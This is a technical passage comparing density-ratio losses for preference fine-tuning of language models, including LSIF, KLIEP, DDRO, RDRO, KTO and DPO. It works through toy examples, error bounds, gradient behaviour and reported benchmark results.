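| Logistic regression | t log t - (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_den[log(1 + r)] + E_num[log(1 + 1/r)] | 1.75 times | 2 times |
| KLIEP without its constraint (KL loss) | t log t - t | E_den[r] - E_num[log r] | 7 times | 100 times |
| LSIF | (t - 1)²/2 | ½ E_den[r²] - E_num[r] | 49 times | 10,000 times |

Kim and colleagues apply Basu's power divergence to preference pairs. This family has an adjustable parameter that moves it smoothly from KLIEP to LSIF.

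All three losses are minimized by the same estimate if the model can represent the true ratio, but by different estimates if it can't. Suppose a model has one adjustable number u, and must estimate p+/p- as 1/u for A, 1 for B and u for C. The true ratios are 0.43, 1.4 and 7. Even with unlimited data, minimizing the logistic loss gives u = 3, the KL loss 4.3 and LSIF 6.9. The LSIF estimate is almost exact for C, but for A it is 0.14, a third of the true ratio, even though A has 70% of the probability under p-.

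This limits what a consistency proof guarantees. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) shows that Bregman estimates converge to the best approximation within the chosen class of models. The choice of f determines which approximation is best.

### A separate network or the policy's own ratio

Any of these losses can train a separate scoring network, whose output is the estimated log-ratio. The network can represent any ratio, so the denominator samples can come from p- or from another model. But the network provides only a reward, so developers still have to train a policy on that reward. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this two-step process as complex and unstable.

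The alternative is to estimate the ratio as pi_theta/pi_ref. If the true ratio is p+/pi_ref, the estimate is exact when pi_theta equals p+, so fitting the ratio also trains the policy. Takahashi and colleagues build their method on this estimator. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same form for language models that act over several turns.

This form can match a target ratio only if that ratio averages 1 over responses from pi_ref, because the probabilities under pi_theta sum to one and so pi_theta/pi_ref always averages 1. In the example, p+/pi_ref meets this condition, since pi_ref × p+/pi_ref is p+, which sums to one. The ratio p+/p- averages 2.03 over pi_ref, so no policy can match it.

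If developers fit pi_theta/pi_ref to samples of p+ and p- anyway, the result depends heavily on the loss. The best possible policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about (0.19, 0.32, 0.49) under the logistic loss, (0.17, 0.29, 0.55) under the KL loss and (0, 0.17, 0.83) under LSIF. If the denominator samples came from pi_ref instead, all three losses would give p+. This matters in practice because Xiao, Yuan and colleagues use rejected responses in place of reference responses. They report that this works well empirically, but the resulting policy isn't generally the distribution of chosen responses.

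Higuchi and Suzuki handle non-preferred samples differently. They use the mixture assumption to write the inverse ratio p-/p+ in terms of the policy:

```
[pi_ref(y|x) / pi_theta(y|x) - alpha] / (1 - alpha)
```

This expression equals p-/p+ when pi_theta is p+, so the normalisation problem disappears. But it becomes negative if pi_theta(y|x) rises above pi_ref(y|x)/alpha, and a density ratio can't be negative. In the example, this happens for C when pi_theta gives it a probability above 0.4.

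When the denominator samples come from pi_ref, normalisation also makes the KL loss term E_den[r] equal 1 in expectation, whatever the policy. This leaves only -E_num[log r] to minimise, which is the loss for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the numerator samples, up to a constant. The denominator samples contribute only sampling noise to the gradient.

Many methods scale the policy's log-ratio by beta. This can conflict with normalisation in a loss that scores responses one at a time, though not in DPO, where any constant cancels within a pair. Fitting beta × log(pi_theta/pi_ref) to log(p+/pi_ref) with beta = 0.5 would require probabilities of pi_ref × (p+/pi_ref)², which sum to 1.20 rather than 1 in the example.

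Xiao, Li and colleagues also add a constant to the scaled log-ratio, and describe this as extra weight on the demonstrations. Their loss averages each set of samples separately, so it can estimate the ratio exactly only if beta is 1 and the constant is 0. But in their experiments, benchmark accuracy rose as they increased the constant, and small values of beta usually did better than large ones. So the settings that score best on benchmarks don't always estimate the ratio correctly.

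### Losses that fall without limit

In the unlucky sample, C appears 35 times among 100 preferred draws and never among the non-preferred. Its only contribution to the LSIF loss is then -0.35 × r(C), so raising r(C) lowers the loss without limit. The KL loss also falls without limit, though more slowly, because C contributes -0.35 × log r(C). The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but it keeps decreasing as r(C) increases, so the estimate still grows without bound.

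With text, almost every response in one sample is missing from the other. A large neural network can exploit this by raising the ratio for responses in the numerator sample without raising it for similar responses in the denominator sample, which a less flexible model can't do. Kato and Teshima call the result "train-loss hacking" and observe that earlier work mostly used simple models, which hid the problem.

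Using the policy's own ratio, pi_theta/pi_ref, gives no useful protection. The ratio can't exceed 1/pi_ref, because no probability exceeds 1, but that limit is about 10^60 for a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half under pi_ref.

A simple cap on the ratio doesn't solve the problem either. The network can still set the ratio to the cap on every numerator sample and to zero on every denominator sample. Kato and Teshima instead assume that the true ratio has an upper bound, choose a constant c smaller than one over that bound, and rearrange the loss. For LSIF the result is

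```
-E_num[r - (c/2) × r²] + max(0, ½ E_den[r²] - (c/2) × E_num[r²])
```

Without the max, the two terms containing c cancel, leaving the ordinary LSIF loss. If the bound holds, p_den - c × p_num is never negative, so the quantity inside the max can't be negative for the full distributions. A negative value on a sample is therefore a sign of overfitting, and replacing it with zero stops the network from lowering the loss that way. In an optional variant, training takes a step that raises the quantity whenever it turns negative.

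The corrected loss can't fall below -1/(2c), but a perfectly flexible network could reach this minimum by setting the ratio to 1/c on every numerator sample. The evidence for the correction is therefore experimental. In one experiment, Kato and Teshima trained a small image network on 1,000 photographs of vehicles and 1,000 from a mixture of vehicles and animals, where the true ratio can't exceed 2. The corrected losses separated vehicles from animals better than either the uncorrected losses or a capped version of LSIF, and the exact value of c didn't matter much.

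Another test of the correction used two bell-shaped distributions whose centres differ by 1 in a single dimension, with 1,000 samples from each. The true ratio is unbounded in this case, which violates the method's main assumption. In 10 dimensions, the correction still cut the mean squared error of a neural LSIF estimate from 1.27 to 0.83 at the best setting. In 50 dimensions, it cut the error from 8.72 to 1.61, but a poor setting was no better than no correction.

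In 50 dimensions, the correction prevented a severe failure, but the network still learned very little about the ratio. If the error is an average over the denominator distribution, guessing a ratio of 1 everywhere would give an error of about 1.72. Text varies in far more ways than these samples do, so a stable training loss is weak evidence of an accurate estimate.

For language models, the main obstacle to using the correction is knowing the bound on the density ratio. When responses are sampled from pi_ref and each is given a single label, p+/pi_ref is bounded by 1/alpha, so c can be any value below alpha. The ratio p+/p- has no such general bound, which is one reason Takahashi and colleagues prefer a relative density ratio.

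### Which estimator suits which data

Benchmark results give little reason to prefer one loss to another. Xiao, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, with the model's own responses as the denominator. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Training loss | GSM8K | HumanEval |
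|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Logistic | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| KLIEP | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| LSIF | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The logistic loss scored highest on both GSM8K and HumanEval, but the differences between the ratio losses are small compared with the noise. The standard error is about 1.3 points on GSM8K, which has about 1,300 test questions, and nearly 4 points on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues also found no consistent winner. On GSM8K, the logistic loss did best with a Mistral model and the KL loss did best with a Llama 3 model.

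The choice therefore has to depend mostly on the data and the purpose. The logistic loss is the sensible default for long responses with samples from both distributions, because it has a lower limit and a few very large ratios can't dominate it. Higuchi and Suzuki chose it for its simplicity.

LSIF is better suited to ratios with a known and fairly low upper limit, such as p+/pi_ref with alpha near 0.5. It is most attractive when the ratio will be used as an importance weight, because its loss is the squared error of the weight itself. It should include the non-negative correction when the network is large.

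KLIEP makes sense when the weights must average 1 and a separate model supplies them. With the policy's own ratio and samples from pi_ref, it offers little beyond supervised fine-tuning. Kernel mean matching is for weighting a small, fixed dataset when there is a good measure of similarity between texts. Its table of similarities grows with the square of the sample size, so 100,000 denominator samples would need 10 billion entries.

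The form of the model should depend on where the denominator samples come from. If they come from pi_ref and the goal is a trained policy, modeling the ratio as pi_theta/pi_ref avoids a second stage of training. If they are rejected responses or the output of other models, a separate network is safer, unless a formula like Higuchi and Suzuki's connects the policy to the ratio. None of these choices helps much when the two sets of responses overlap too little to compare.

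## Fitting the ratio to responses labelled good or bad

Labels on single responses are the simplest data for estimating a ratio, because each labelled response is a sample from p+ or p-. Two methods use such labels to train a policy without a separate reward model. Higuchi and Suzuki proposed direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), which models the ratio p-/p+. Takahashi and colleagues proposed relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), which replaces that ratio with one that has an upper limit. In both methods, the ideal policy is p+, the reference model conditioned on approval.

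### Direct density ratio optimization

DDRO uses the mixture assumption, pi_ref = alpha × p+ + (1 - alpha) × p- with one alpha for all prompts, to write p-/p+ in terms of the policy:

```
g_theta(y|x) = [pi_ref(y|x) / pi_theta(y|x) - alpha] / (1 - alpha)
```

Training fits g_theta to p-/p+ with the logistic loss, this time with p- as the numerator distribution:

```
E_p+[ log(1 + g_theta) ] + E_p-[ log(1 + 1/g_theta) ]
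```

The first term of the loss falls when g_theta is small on preferred responses, and the second falls when g_theta is large on non-preferred ones. Because g_theta shrinks as pi_theta grows, lowering the loss makes preferred responses more likely and non-preferred responses less likely.

In the running example, training starts with pi_theta = pi_ref, so g_theta is 1 for every response and the loss is 2 × log 2, or 1.39. The true values of p-/p+ are 2.33 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.14 for C. g_theta matches these values when the policy equals p+ = (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), where the loss is 1.17.

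The full DDRO objective also includes beta × KL(pi_theta || pi_ref), which is meant to stop the model losing abilities it had before training. Takahashi and colleagues point out that Higuchi and Suzuki leave this term out of the gradient to keep training stable. The term therefore changes the reported loss but not the trained model. If the gradient included it, it would pull the best policy away from p+ and towards the reference.

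### The error bound

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is statistically consistent: as the labelled data grow, the fitted policy converges to p+. Write pi_hat for the policy that minimises the loss on N preferred and M non-preferred responses. In the form that Takahashi and colleagues restate it, the bound is

```
average of E_p+[(pi_hat - p+)²]
    ≤ 2(1 - alpha)² / (alpha² × m² × k)  ×  [ E_best + 4L × (R_N + R_M) ]
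```

where the average on the left is over possible datasets. The terms on the right have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E_best | The lowest estimation error any policy in the model class can reach with unlimited data, which is zero if the class contains p+ |
| R_N, R_M | Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the model class can fit random labels on N or M examples and usually shrink like 1/√N and 1/√M |
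| L | How fast the loss can change as the estimated ratio changes, which grows with the largest value of p-/p+ |
| k | The smallest curvature of the convex function behind the loss |
| m | The smallest nonzero probability that p+ gives to any response to any prompt |

With a fixed model class that contains p+, the right-hand side goes to zero as N and M grow, which is the consistency result. But the bound divides by m², which can be extremely small. If the rarest preferred response has 200 tokens and each has a probability of one half, m is about 6 × 10^-61 and 1/m² is about 3 × 10^120. No dataset could offset a factor of that size, so the theorem describes limiting behavior and gives no useful guarantee for a training set of 10,000 labels.

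The error on the left-hand side is also a weak measure for text. Suppose p+ spreads its probability evenly over a million good responses, and a policy spreads its own evenly over a million bad ones. The policy never produces a good response, yet its error is only (10^-6)², or 10^-12. With long responses, the squared difference between probabilities is tiny for nearly any policy.

For the logistic loss, the curvature at ratio t is 1/(t × (1 + t)), which approaches zero as t grows, so k can be positive only if the ratios also stay below some limit.

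### Cyclic preferences and the consistency claim

The argument for DDRO relies largely on the failures of the Bradley–Terry model. No set of rewards can reproduce the standard example, the cycle described earlier in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds.

DPO has the same problem because it puts implicit rewards into the same formula. With balanced data from this cycle, DPO can do no better than assign all three responses the same reward and predict 50% for every comparison, however much data it has.

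DDRO does not assume such a formula, but it doesn't represent the cycle either, because a distribution over single responses does not show which response beats which. Suppose the reference produces A, B and C equally often, and p+ is the distribution of winners in pairs drawn from the reference. Then p+ is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as if annotators had chosen by tossing a coin.

In this case, DPO and DDRO end at the same policy. DPO's implicit rewards are equal, so its policy stays at the uniform reference, and DDRO converges to p+, which is also uniform. The cycle contradicts DPO's choice model, but DDRO does not learn a better policy.

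An estimator is consistent with respect to a particular target, and DPO and DDRO have different targets. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO with enough suitable data converges to the policy proportional to pi_ref × exp(r/beta), which is generally not p+. Calling DPO inconsistent because it doesn't converge to p+ assumes that every method should aim for p+. Both papers call p+ "true human preferences", which makes one set of annotators' labels sound more fundamental than they are.

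How the labels were made therefore matters as much as convergence. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that a widely used version collapses these ratings into one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favour one of them. A consistent method trained on enough such labels would reproduce that choice.

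DDRO also replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption with the mixture assumption. The mixture assumption, which can also be wrong, is about where the responses came from and how often annotators approved them, not about how people choose.

### Gradient spikes and negative probabilities

The DDRO loss is easiest to analyse at alpha = 0.5. Write r for pi_theta(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x). Then 1 + g_theta is 2/r, and the losses on single responses are

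```
preferred:       log 2 - log r
non-preferred:   -log(1 - r/2)
```

The preferred loss is just the loss for supervised fine-tuning plus a constant, and it falls for as long as r rises. This conflicts with the mixture assumption, under which the non-preferred probability that the policy implies is 2 × pi_ref - pi_theta. For response C, with pi_ref = 0.2, the numbers are:

| pi_theta for C | Loss when C is preferred | Implied p- for C |
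|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | -0.41 | -0.2 |

At 0.6 the policy implies a negative probability, yet the loss is lower than at 0.4, where the implied probability was still valid.

Rejected responses normally prevent this, because their loss term, -log(1 - r/2), goes to infinity as r approaches 2. If C appears even occasionally among them, the loss goes to infinity as C's probability approaches 0.4. But this penalty applies only to responses that appear in the rejected data.

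The barrier disappears if the example is changed to p+ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and p- = (0.7, 0.3, 0), because annotators then never reject C. With alpha = 0.5, the reference is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Even with unlimited data, p+ no longer minimizes the DDRO loss, which falls from 1.03 at p+ to 0.93 at about (0.19, 0.21, 0.60), where the implied p- for C is -0.2. The policy converges to p+ only if training excludes every policy whose probability for some response exceeds pi_ref/alpha, and a language model with ordinary parameters has no such restriction. The problem affects more responses in a finite text dataset than in this example, since almost no preferred response also appears word for word among the rejected ones.

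The same barrier makes training unstable. For a non-preferred response, the gradient of the loss is r/(2 - r) times the gradient of log pi_theta(y|x). This coefficient is 1 at the start of training, 19 at r = 1.9 and 199 at r = 1.99, so a single response with r close to 2 can outweigh the rest of its batch. The loss pushes r down for non-preferred responses, but an update that makes similar preferred responses more likely can raise it. For a 200-token response, r reaches 2 if each token becomes only 0.35% more probable.

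Higuchi and Suzuki observed these gradient spikes and limited them by applying the function S(t) = log sigma(t) to each response's loss before averaging. S always increases with t, so lowering a response's loss still lowers its transformed loss. But S flattens for large t, so very large losses no longer produce very large gradients. At alpha = 0.5, the coefficient for a non-preferred response becomes r/(4 - r), which rises only to 1 as r approaches 2.

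Takahashi and colleagues correctly object that this changes the objective, so the consistency theorem no longer covers the loss that DDRO uses in practice. Training minimises an average loss, and applying an increasing function to each response's loss can change which policy has the lowest average, even though it preserves the order of the losses on any single response. In the running example, p+ is (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), but the transformed loss is lowest at about (0.06, 0.54, 0.40) among policies for which it is defined. Response C is then exactly at its limit of twice the reference probability.

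The shift isn't necessarily harmful, since annotators would approve about 68% of that policy's responses, compared with 60% under p+. But good benchmark results for DDRO can't count as evidence for the theorem, because the loss that produced them has a different optimum.

The transformation also leaves the incentive on preferred responses in place. Their coefficient becomes -r/(2 + r), and a negative coefficient means that training raises the response's probability. The coefficient is -0.33 at the start of training and approaches -1 as r increases, so the loss pushes a preferred response's probability up more strongly the further it has already risen above the reference.

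### Relative density ratio optimization

RDRO keeps the mixture assumption and turns the ratio over. Its target is the relative density ratio

```
p+(y|x) / [alpha × p+(y|x) + (1 - alpha) × p-(y|x)]
```

The denominator is at least alpha × p+, so the ratio can't exceed 1/alpha. If p- is zero, the ratio equals 1/alpha. At alpha = 0 it reduces to the ordinary ratio p+/p-, which has no upper limit. With p+ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and p- = (0.7, 0.3, 0), the two ratios compare as follows.

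| Response | pi_ref | p+/p- | Relative ratio, alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | infinite | 2 |

DDRO models the inverse, p-/p+, which is zero at C. It becomes infinite for a response that annotators always reject.

Under the mixture assumption the denominator of the relative ratio is pi_ref. The model ratio is therefore simply r = pi_theta/pi_ref, and it equals the target when pi_theta is p+. To get the loss, let T = log r and write softplus(T) for log(1 + exp(T)). The logistic loss with p+ as the numerator and pi_ref as the denominator is

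```
E_ref[ softplus(T) ] + E_p+[ softplus(T) - T ]
```

There are no separate samples from pi_ref, only labelled ones. But the mixture assumption says that an average over pi_ref is alpha times the average over p+ plus (1 - alpha) times the average over p-. Substituting this and collecting terms leaves a loss for each kind of label:

```
preferred:       (1 + alpha) × softplus(T) - T
non-preferred:   (1 - alpha) × softplus(T)
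```

The slope of softplus(T) is sigma(T), so the coefficients on the gradient of log pi_theta(y|x) are

```
preferred:       (1 + alpha) × sigma(T) - 1
non-preferred:   (1 - alpha) × sigma(T)
```

At the start of training, T is 0 and sigma(T) is 0.5. With alpha = 0.5, the coefficients are -0.25 for a preferred response and 0.25 for a non-preferred one. As a preferred response becomes more likely, its coefficient rises, reaching zero when sigma(T) = 1/(1 + alpha), or equivalently r = 1/alpha. Beyond that point the coefficient is positive, and training pushes the response's probability back down. The next table compares the coefficients of the three losses at alpha = 0.5.

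| r | Preferred: DDRO | Preferred: DDRO with fix | Preferred: RDRO | Non-preferred: DDRO | Non-preferred: DDRO with fix | Non-preferred: RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -1 | -0.20 | -0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | -1 | -0.33 | -0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | -1 | -0.43 | -0.10 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.9 | -1 | -0.49 | -0.02 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 | -1 | -0.50 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0.33 |
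| 4 | -1 | -0.67 | 0.20 | undefined | undefined | 0.40 |

For any alpha, the RDRO coefficient stays between -1 and alpha for preferred responses and between 0 and 1 - alpha for non-preferred ones. These bounds apply to each response before the gradients in a batch are combined. Takahashi and colleagues distinguish this from gradient clipping, which shrinks the combined gradient after a few extreme responses may already have set its direction. They still used clipping in their experiments because RDRO doesn't limit the gradient of log pi_theta.

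RDRO also handles the example in which annotators never reject C. At p+, response A has r = 0.6, and its coefficient is -0.4375 when it is preferred and 0.1875 when it is not. These cancel when weighted by A's probabilities under p+ and p-, which are 0.3 and 0.7. B's coefficients cancel as well, and C's coefficient when preferred is zero because its r is 2. The loss therefore has its minimum at p+ without any restriction on the policy. This is an improvement on DDRO that doesn't depend on the error bound.

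Takahashi and colleagues also claim a much tighter bound. It has 2/(alpha × k) in place of the factor containing 1/m², and its L depends on 1/alpha and not on the largest value of p-/p+. Some of the difference comes from how the DDRO bound was derived. The error in DDRO's policy can be written exactly as

```
pi_theta - p+ = -(1 - alpha) × (g_theta - p-/p+) × pi_theta × (p+ / pi_ref)
```

Since pi_theta is at most 1 and p+/pi_ref is at most 1/alpha, the policy error is at most (1 - alpha)/alpha times the ratio error. The factor 1/m² isn't needed at this step. Small probabilities still affect DDRO through L and k, because p-/p+ can be very large where p+ is very small.

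RDRO's bound may also contain a large hidden constant. Its proof combines the loss's sensitivity to the ratio pi_theta/pi_ref with the complexity of the probabilities pi_theta. Converting from one to the other appears to require dividing by the smallest reference probability, which would bring back factors like 10^60. The behaviour of RDRO's gradients is a better argument for it than this bound.

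Like any cap on the ratio, the upper limit doesn't prevent overfitting. In the running example, A's true ratio is 0.6, but if a long answer of type A happened to get one good label, a flexible network could push that answer's estimated ratio towards 2. The limit keeps such errors small for preferred responses, so Takahashi and colleagues drop the KL penalty and use alpha to control distance from the reference.

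### Kahneman–Tversky optimization as the baseline

The main competitor for data of this kind is Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly. With T again for the log-ratio, and z for a reference point, the loss on a single response is

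```
preferred:       w+ × [1 - sigma(beta × (T - z))]
non-preferred:   w- × [1 - sigma(beta × (z - T))]
```

The reference point z estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so a response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above the policy's average. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the weights w+ and w- as loss aversion. Developers also use them to balance unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

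KTO's loss contains the same log-ratio as the other methods, but it doesn't estimate p+/p-. Hold z fixed and let u = sigma(beta × (T - z)). With equal weights and equally many labels of each kind, the average loss contributed by a response is p+ × (1 - u) + p- × u. This is a straight line in u, so the loss is lowest when u is as high as possible if p+ is greater than p-, and as low as possible if p+ is smaller. In the running example, the loss therefore pushes u as high as possible for both B, with a ratio of 1.4, and C, with a ratio of 7. Only the limits on the policy's total probability and the shrinking gradient near 0 and 1 keep u from reaching these extremes.

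Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made KTO's training data by splitting preference pairs into single labelled responses. They were motivated partly by the results of an even simpler baseline, an offline version of PPO with rewards of +1 for chosen and -1 for rejected responses, which performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B. They conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

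### What the experiments found

Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO performed better than existing methods in their experiments. Takahashi and colleagues later ran a direct comparison of KTO, DDRO and RDRO on four instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3. They used two datasets:

- **UF-G** is a subset of UltraFeedback selected for helpfulness, with 6,088 preferred and 9,644 non-preferred responses. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the labels, and each prompt has only one labelled response.
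- **MIX-14K** has 6,750 responses of each kind, drawn equally from three public datasets. It comes from preference pairs, so every prompt has both a preferred and a non-preferred response.

The researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds, each time for one pass over the data. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Length control adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. On MIX-14K, the researchers also trained models on the original pairs with DPO and SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

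| Data and method | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-3B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G: KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G: DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G: RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K: KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K: DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K: RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K pairs: DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| MIX-14K pairs: SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

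RDRO's best result is on UF-G with Llama-8B, where it won 17.3% of comparisons, DDRO won 15.7% and KTO won 9.3%. Takahashi and colleagues found RDRO's lead over both methods on UF-G statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, DDRO and RDRO are nearly tied.

The significance tests account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test prompts. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 17% a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. Testing every method on the same prompts makes comparisons more precise than this, but a lead of 1.6 points on one benchmark is still modest evidence.

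DPO beats all three label-based methods on the Qwen models, with a win rate of 12.4% against RDRO's 8.8% on Qwen-3B. The order reverses on Llama-3B. The comparison isn't equal, because only DPO used information about which responses were paired, but it suggests that people who already have pairs can reduce the win rate by almost a third if they discard the pairing. Neither method's theory predicts which of the two will do better on a given model family.

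The win-rate results include no row for the models before training, so they show which method did better but not whether any method improved an already tuned model.

KTO's poor result on UF-G should be interpreted with caution. Llama-8B scored 0.19 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, after KTO training on UF-G, compared with 0.62 after DDRO and 0.70 after RDRO. The same model scored 0.67 after KTO training on MIX-14K. The score of 0.19 looks more like the result of a failed training run than of a slightly worse method.

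Unequal label counts are one possible cause. The KTO code that the researchers used sets both label weights to 1 by default. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, advises raising the weight on the rarer label until the weighted ratio of good to bad is between 1:1 and 4:3. UF-G's unweighted ratio is about 0.63:1, and Takahashi and colleagues mention no adjustment in their description of the set-up. With default weights, KTO would favour raising a response's probability only if p+/p- exceeded 1.58, so in the running example it would lower B's probability as well as A's. On MIX-14K, which is balanced, KTO keeps up with the other methods except on Llama-8B. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO can tolerate extreme imbalances, matching DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. A run on UF-G with adjusted weights would show whether the imbalance is the cause.

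Takahashi and colleagues also tracked Llama-8B during training on UF-G. DDRO with the log-sigmoid fix had small gradients, but its log-ratios moved far from zero on both preferred and non-preferred responses. RDRO had larger gradients, but its log-ratios moved less while still separating the two. Small gradients alone are therefore poor evidence that a policy has stayed close to its reference. These results fit the coefficients above, since the gradient of the fixed DDRO loss on a preferred response never reaches zero, while RDRO's does.

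### When alpha is wrong

DDRO and RDRO both need a value for alpha, and Takahashi and colleagues used the share of preferred labels. For MIX-14K that share reflects only how the dataset was built, because splitting each pair into one good and one bad response always gives equal numbers of good and bad labels, even if annotators would have approved of nearly all the responses or almost none.

To test how much this matters, they trained RDRO with a range of alpha values. It beat DDRO on UF-G at every value they tried and remained comparable on MIX-14K. They conclude that alpha doesn't need precise tuning.

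The running example suggests why. Suppose the true alpha is 0.5 and the data are unlimited. If RDRO uses the correct alpha, annotators would approve 60% of the resulting policy's responses. They would approve 64% with alpha set to 0.3 and 56% with alpha set to 0.7. A lower alpha permits larger ratios and gives a more selective policy, much as a lower beta does. The win rate changes slowly with alpha, but the policy no longer converges to p+ at either wrong value. The sensitivity test is good evidence that RDRO is practical to use, but it isn't evidence that the mixture assumption holds.

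Prompts of unequal difficulty cause a further problem, because both methods assume that prompts have the same distribution in the preferred and non-preferred sets. Suppose half the labelled responses answer easy prompts and half answer hard ones, and annotators approve 90% of the responses to easy prompts but 10% of those to hard prompts. Then 90% of the preferred responses answer easy prompts, and 90% of the non-preferred responses answer hard ones. The ratio that best fits these labels would average 1.8 over the reference's responses to easy prompts and 0.2 over those to hard ones. No policy can have those averages, because pi_theta/pi_ref averages 1 on every prompt. The loss would partly reflect which prompts were easy, which the policy can't change. Collecting several labelled responses per prompt would reduce the problem.

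The assumption fails in a different way when other models wrote the responses, as with UltraFeedback. In the earlier case, the responses come from a source that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while pi_ref remains (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The preferred distribution is then (0.62, 0.15, 0.23), which favours A because the source produces it so often. Annotators would approve 47% of the responses from a policy that matched this distribution, compared with 50% from the reference.

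RDRO doesn't converge to that distribution, so the consistency guarantee fails here, but the resulting policy is better. RDRO's loss compares preferred responses with the labelled mixture, so the source's tendency to produce some responses more often than others largely cancels. With alpha set to the observed share of 0.39, its best policy is about (0.36, 0.31, 0.33). Annotators would approve 58% of this policy's responses.

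## Fitting the ratio to preference pairs

A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred, not whether either was good, so pairs can't supply approved and rejected samples as single labels do. They can be used to estimate the odds that the label would have been reversed, and DPO does this by logistic regression. Kim and colleagues derived a family of alternative losses from this fact, and papers from 2026 extend the idea to single tokens, safety labels and ranked lists.

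### DPO as ratio estimation

For two responses a and b to a prompt, define

```
R_data(a, b) = P(b beats a) / P(a beats b)
```

If annotators choose a 80% of the time, R_data(a, b) is 0.25.

R_data(a, b) is a density ratio over ordered pairs. The original dataset lists the winner of each pair first, and a second dataset reverses every pair. If a and b are compared with frequency Q, the ordering (a, b) has frequency Q × P(a beats b) in the original dataset and Q × P(b beats a) in the reversed one. R_data(a, b) is the reversed dataset's frequency divided by the original's. Each labelled pair therefore provides one sample from the denominator distribution and, once reversed, one sample from the numerator distribution.

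Q cancels, so R_data doesn't depend on which models wrote the responses or how often they wrote them. The ratio of chosen to rejected responses does depend on both, because a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with.

The policy's version of the ratio is

```
R_theta(a, b) = { [pi_theta(b|x) × pi_ref(a|x)] / [pi_theta(a|x) × pi_ref(b|x)] }^beta
              = exp(implicit reward of b - implicit reward of a)
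```

Training starts with R_theta = 1 for every pair. The logistic loss for ratio estimation is log(1 + R_theta) for an original pair and log(1 + 1/R_theta) for a reversed one. Reversing a pair inverts R_theta, so the two losses are equal. Their average is log(1 + R_theta) for the original pair, which is the DPO loss.

R_data compares two possible labels for one pair, whereas p+/p- compares how common one response is in two sets of responses. In the running example, C beats A 74% of the time under the log-ratio rewards, so R_data(C, A) is 0.34. C's density ratios are 1.75 against the reference and 7 against p-. The two kinds of ratio are connected here only because the example assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which R_data(C, A) equals A's ratio to the reference divided by C's, 0.6/1.75.

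### Bregman preference optimization

Kim and colleagues call their generalisation Bregman preference optimization (BPO). It starts from the optimal policy of RLHF, pi*, which is proportional to pi_ref × exp(r/beta). Dividing the probability of one response by that of another removes the partition function and leaves the exponential of the difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that exponential is the odds of winning. Therefore

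```
pi*(a|x) / pi*(b|x) = [pi_ref(a|x) / pi_ref(b|x)] × [P(a beats b) / P(b beats a)]^(1/beta)
```

For C and A at beta = 1, this is (0.2/0.5) × (1.75/0.6), or 1.17. B and A also give 1.17. Since the three probabilities sum to one, these two ratios fix the whole policy at (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). In general, a policy that has the right ratio for every pair is the optimal policy, so there is no need to estimate a reward or a partition function. (If a reward model already supplies both rewards, taking the logarithm of the identity and fitting the reward difference by least squares gives the loss of REBEL, a method for distilling a reward model into a policy.)

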